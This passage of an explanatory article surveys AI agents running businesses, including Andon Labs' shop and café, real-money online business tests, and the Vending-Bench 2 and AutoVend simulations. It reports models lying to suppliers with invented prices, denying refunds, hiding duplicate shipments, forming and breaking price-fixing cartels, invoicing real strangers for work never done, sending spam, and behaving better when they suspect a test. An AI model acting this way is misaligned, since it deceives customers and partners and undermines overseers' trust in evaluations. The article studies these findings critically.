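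Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In mid-August, four months after opening, the shop had still not made a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). If the rent comes out of the original $100,000, the rent alone would use up the money in a little over 13 months, with almost two years left on the lease.

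These losses probably do not include the cost of running Luna. The agent told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handles all of its computing. A model's description of its own setup is weak evidence, but this one fits the rest of the arrangement.

Backlund thought Luna could do each necessary task, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but perhaps lacked something more strategic. That seems fair, since the shop's job interviews were well run but it had too many candles.

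### Who fired the employee?

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, and several headlines presented this as the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only given warnings and arranged extra training. Stan reports that Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

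Andon Labs, which legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, therefore both raised the question and made the final decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, likewise felt that the humans had led Luna to the firing. Luna did make its own judgement in between, which was hardly harsh. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

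Luna was less careful about the replacement. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had already missed one interview.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the San Francisco shop. Human baristas make the food and coffee and take instructions over Slack from Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) and Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) appeared three days apart in May. Landymore's full headline adds that the AI was "Inexorably Driving It Out of Business".

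Landymore cites Associated Press figures showing that the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. If Mona paid for everything out of the budget and the takings were kept separate, the café was about $10,000 down. If the takings went back into the budget and Mona spent them too, it was about $16,000 down.

Andon Labs hoped that the losses came mainly from setting up, since a new café has to spend a lot before it can sell anything. Mona did much of the setup well, arranging electricity and internet, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily ordering. It sometimes bought too much bread, and sometimes ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

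Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed Mona's limited context window, because the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. This could explain repeat orders, but it doesn't explain the tomatoes well, or the 3,000 gloves if Mona bought them in a single order. Requiring Mona to check a stock list before each purchase would help with the forgetting, as the inventory list at Anthropic's shop apparently did.

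### Research or marketing?

Andon Labs describes the shops as safety research. In its 2025 report, it wrote that it deploys AI-run organisations to expose safety problems "before they can cause widespread harm". Backlund told ABC News that the aim is to understand how models behave in situations that the founders expect to become common (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026).

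Barmann writes that Andon Market has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for the company, but concedes that it may be a preview of what ordinary businesses will do.

The shops can be both research and publicity. Andon Labs has published its agents' embarrassing failures, including invented safety inspections and $1 Cybertrucks, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to advertise. But it benefits from attention whether or not the shops make money, which makes them weaker tests of whether an AI can earn money. Some visitors come to see the AI and would not have come just for the candles. The owner can also treat losses as a cost of research or publicity, which an ordinary shopkeeper cannot do.

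### Finding customers online

In two tests in late 2026, agents were given real money and had to find customers online, without the passersby that an office fridge or a boutique on a busy street gets.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour run in September in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None of them made any money. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half the run, including one that slept for over 40 hours in a row.

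The experiment is most useful for its accounts, because Bottleneck Labs included the cost of the models. It came to about $2,800, compared with $360 for everything else the agents bought.

Andon Labs ran a more orderly version from 30 November. Three of the strongest public models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

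| Model | Sales | Revenue | Combined loss of its five businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128.00 | $1,282 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An earlier model in the same family, GPT-6 Astra, had led Andon Labs' simulated *Vending-Bench 2* in September with an average balance of $15,515. A high score there therefore does not guarantee real sales. Fable's funeral-programme business brought in $338, the most of any single product that Faisal mentions, but also made the largest loss of all 15, at $503.

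Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's results give some support for this. All its sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on an ad bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 and cut Fable's combined loss from $1,013 to about $70, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. But 11 sales in three days are very few to extrapolate from, and the 4% comes from businesses that may have sold quite different things.

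The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models. In Bottleneck Labs' test, that cost averaged $400 per agent over a similar period. Prices and setups differ, so the figure may not apply to Fable's five businesses. If it did, their computing would have cost $2,000, almost three times their revenue.

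## November 2025 to late 2026: rising profits in Vending-Bench 2 and how the models made them

While agents were losing real money in shops and online businesses, newer models were making growing profits in simulation. Andon Labs replaced its first simulated vending machine with Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025, and the best average result nearly tripled over the next ten months.

### A full year with worse suppliers

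The agent still starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot and buys stock by email, but Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices, or make an attractive offer and then swap it for a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, a reliable wholesaler can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

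A Vending-Bench 2 run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. Scores from the first version are not comparable because they also counted unsold stock and could cover as little as a few months.

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the instructions also set a charge of $100 per million tokens of the agent's output. Andon Labs says runs average 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that rate. Either the models take in far more than their final balances suggest, or the charge covers only some of those tokens.

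### How high the scores are

| Date | Best model so far | Mean balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The Gemini figure comes from Futurism and the others from Andon Labs' leaderboard, which averages five runs per model. Opus 5's record in July may have been luck, because it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245 and Andon Labs puts the uncertainty at about $2,100 for Opus 5 and $1,200 for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's lead over both is much clearer.

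The last column uses Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. No one seems to have played the year and earned that much. In the first version of Vending-Bench, the only human tester finished with $844, and two of the models finished with more. An estimate and one person's result are not enough to conclude that people were worse than the models of early 2025 but are four times better than those of late 2026.

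The straight line that Andon Labs fits to the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate the models would reach $63,000 in mid-2031, but a line fitted to so few records is unreliable for predicting scores five years ahead.

The real cost of running the models is small compared with their simulated earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428, and subtracting the fees would cut Astra's lead over it from $1,087 to $381.

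These September results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 came only 12th when Andon Labs tested it in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. On the September figures, 12th place would mean a balance of $7,500 to $8,000. The previous version, Fable 5.1, made $5,422, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro had made ten months earlier, so Anthropic's strongest public models are not its most profitable in the simulation.

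### A contest with an ordinary program

An ordinary computer program doing the same job would be a better baseline than a hypothetical human. In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and several universities published *AutoVend*, which includes such a program for a similar business.

The agent gets 40,000 yuan and 180 simulated days to run 20 machines in factories, offices, shopping areas, housing and campuses. It chooses from 1,372 products, which reach a shared warehouse three days after it orders them. Sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan a day. Stock expires after 30 or 90 days, and the agent pays a fine of 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sells. The researchers modelled the customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines. They tested the simulation against weeks of real data they had held back, and its total sales came within 0.7% of the actual figure.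 They did not check how customers respond to prices.

The rival program estimates demand from the last 30 days and restocks each site weekly. To decide how much to stock, it uses a textbook formula, the newsvendor ratio:

target chance of meeting demand = U / (U + O)

Here U is the profit lost when a customer finds an item sold out, and O is the loss on an item that nobody buys. With hypothetical values of 3 yuan for U and 1 yuan for O, the ratio is 0.75, and the program stocks enough to meet demand three times out of four. It also tries different prices and compares the profits.

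| Operator | Final assets (yuan) | Growth per dollar of model fees (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 |

Each model ran three times. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs beat the program. The other models made basic mistakes. Sonnet 5.5 set good prices, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of all machine-days, even when it had suitable goods in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a campus machine and add four items, though the machine had made only about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. In one run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, although it already had 2,158 units of one of them in the warehouse and had not sold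 any recently.

GPT-6.1 Sol set the worst prices of the five models, missing out on about 600 yuan of profit a day across the network, but it chose better products than the others and kept its machines full. Its fees come to roughly $240 a run, compared with about $3 for DeepSeek, but the extra expense was well worth it at that scale of business.

The study covers one simulated world and leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It still shows that a language model can beat a competent stock-control program, and that making a profit in such a simulation is not in itself impressive. But AutoVend has no suppliers to bargain with, and the models in Vending-Bench 2 make much of their money by bargaining.

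### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs found that the most successful models keep working at a steady rate all year and buy stock cheaply by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers, and that some of them also lie.

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". The claim got it a 40% discount, but according to Claude World it had also bought from competitors. It also avoided paying refunds, and in its review of the year it listed this as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

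Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs calls a false price a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied several times by that standard. In one run it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices.

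Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

### Competing machines in the Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and make agreements, but Andon Labs scores each model separately. The simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

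*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models used human names and knew that their competitors were AI models, but not which ones. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

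Such agreements are fragile. If every model charged $2.15, each would make a profit of 65 cents a bottle and get about a third of the customers. A model that charged one cent less would make 64 cents a bottle and get nearly all the customers, almost tripling its profit until the others responded.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management sent its standard reply, which said that it had received the report and might or might not act on it. It never intervened in any of the games.

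Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. Without being told to, it also went into wholesaling and offered a competitor bulk discounts if the competitor followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games.

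Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. But Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average from solo runs, so it is not evidence that Opus 5 won against other models in the Arena.

### Does dishonesty pay?

These stories could suggest that the models earn more because they lie, and Opus 4.8 seems to support this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their deception. The model also earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.

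But most of the reasons had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In a post that Backlist reproduces, Petersson also named weak resistance to hostile agents as one cause. The model did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory and made it forget more.

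Bargaining is the only reason that could be related to honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and false quotes may have helped.

Comparing more models makes the link look weak:

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods without paying |
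| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented quotes, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and competitors, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices |

The most and least profitable of these seven models were both honest. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that GPT-5.5 nevertheless beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena using clean tactics. Cartels cannot explain any of the solo balances, because a model running alone has no competitors to collude with.

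Fable 5 is another counterexample. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in its Arena games, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and behind Opus 4.7 in solo runs.

A single lie can save a model money, as the soda supplier's 35-cent concession shows. But a model can reach the top of the leaderboard without lying, and lying does not make up for poor management. To measure the effect of lying on profits properly, someone would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, five runs of each would cost about $1,000.

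### Told to do "whatever it takes"

One can object that the models only did as they were asked. Andon Labs told them to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance and said it would judge them only on that. Many of the models also suspected that the business was simulated and so had no real customers to cheat. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

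The instruction does matter, just as it matters that a person who bluffs in a board game is playing a game. These results are weak evidence of how often a model would lie under ordinary instructions. But the models did not treat everything as permitted. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

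Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. This is a good reason not to dismiss the behaviour, though it doesn't show that the same models would cheat real customers. The September test with real money gives some cause for concern, because Qwen 3.8 invoiced real strangers for work it had never done.

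The setting also affects what a safety test finds. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed attributes the discrepancy to different methods. Both findings could be true, because a model that rarely deceives people in a standard audit may do so often in a contest that rewards only money.

Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than they would elsewhere. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that the simulation might punish it, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in one task, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to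 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls tentative, covers a single task of a different kind from Vending-Bench.

In Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 remembered reading about the formula for customer demand, including the reference prices and base sales. According to 新智元, it suspected a trap when a supplier closed and a test question when a customer complained. It was partly right, because Andon Labs had deliberately included both kinds of difficulty. But its suspicion did not help it make money. It bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. About two weeks later, in Andon Labs' test with real money, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales.
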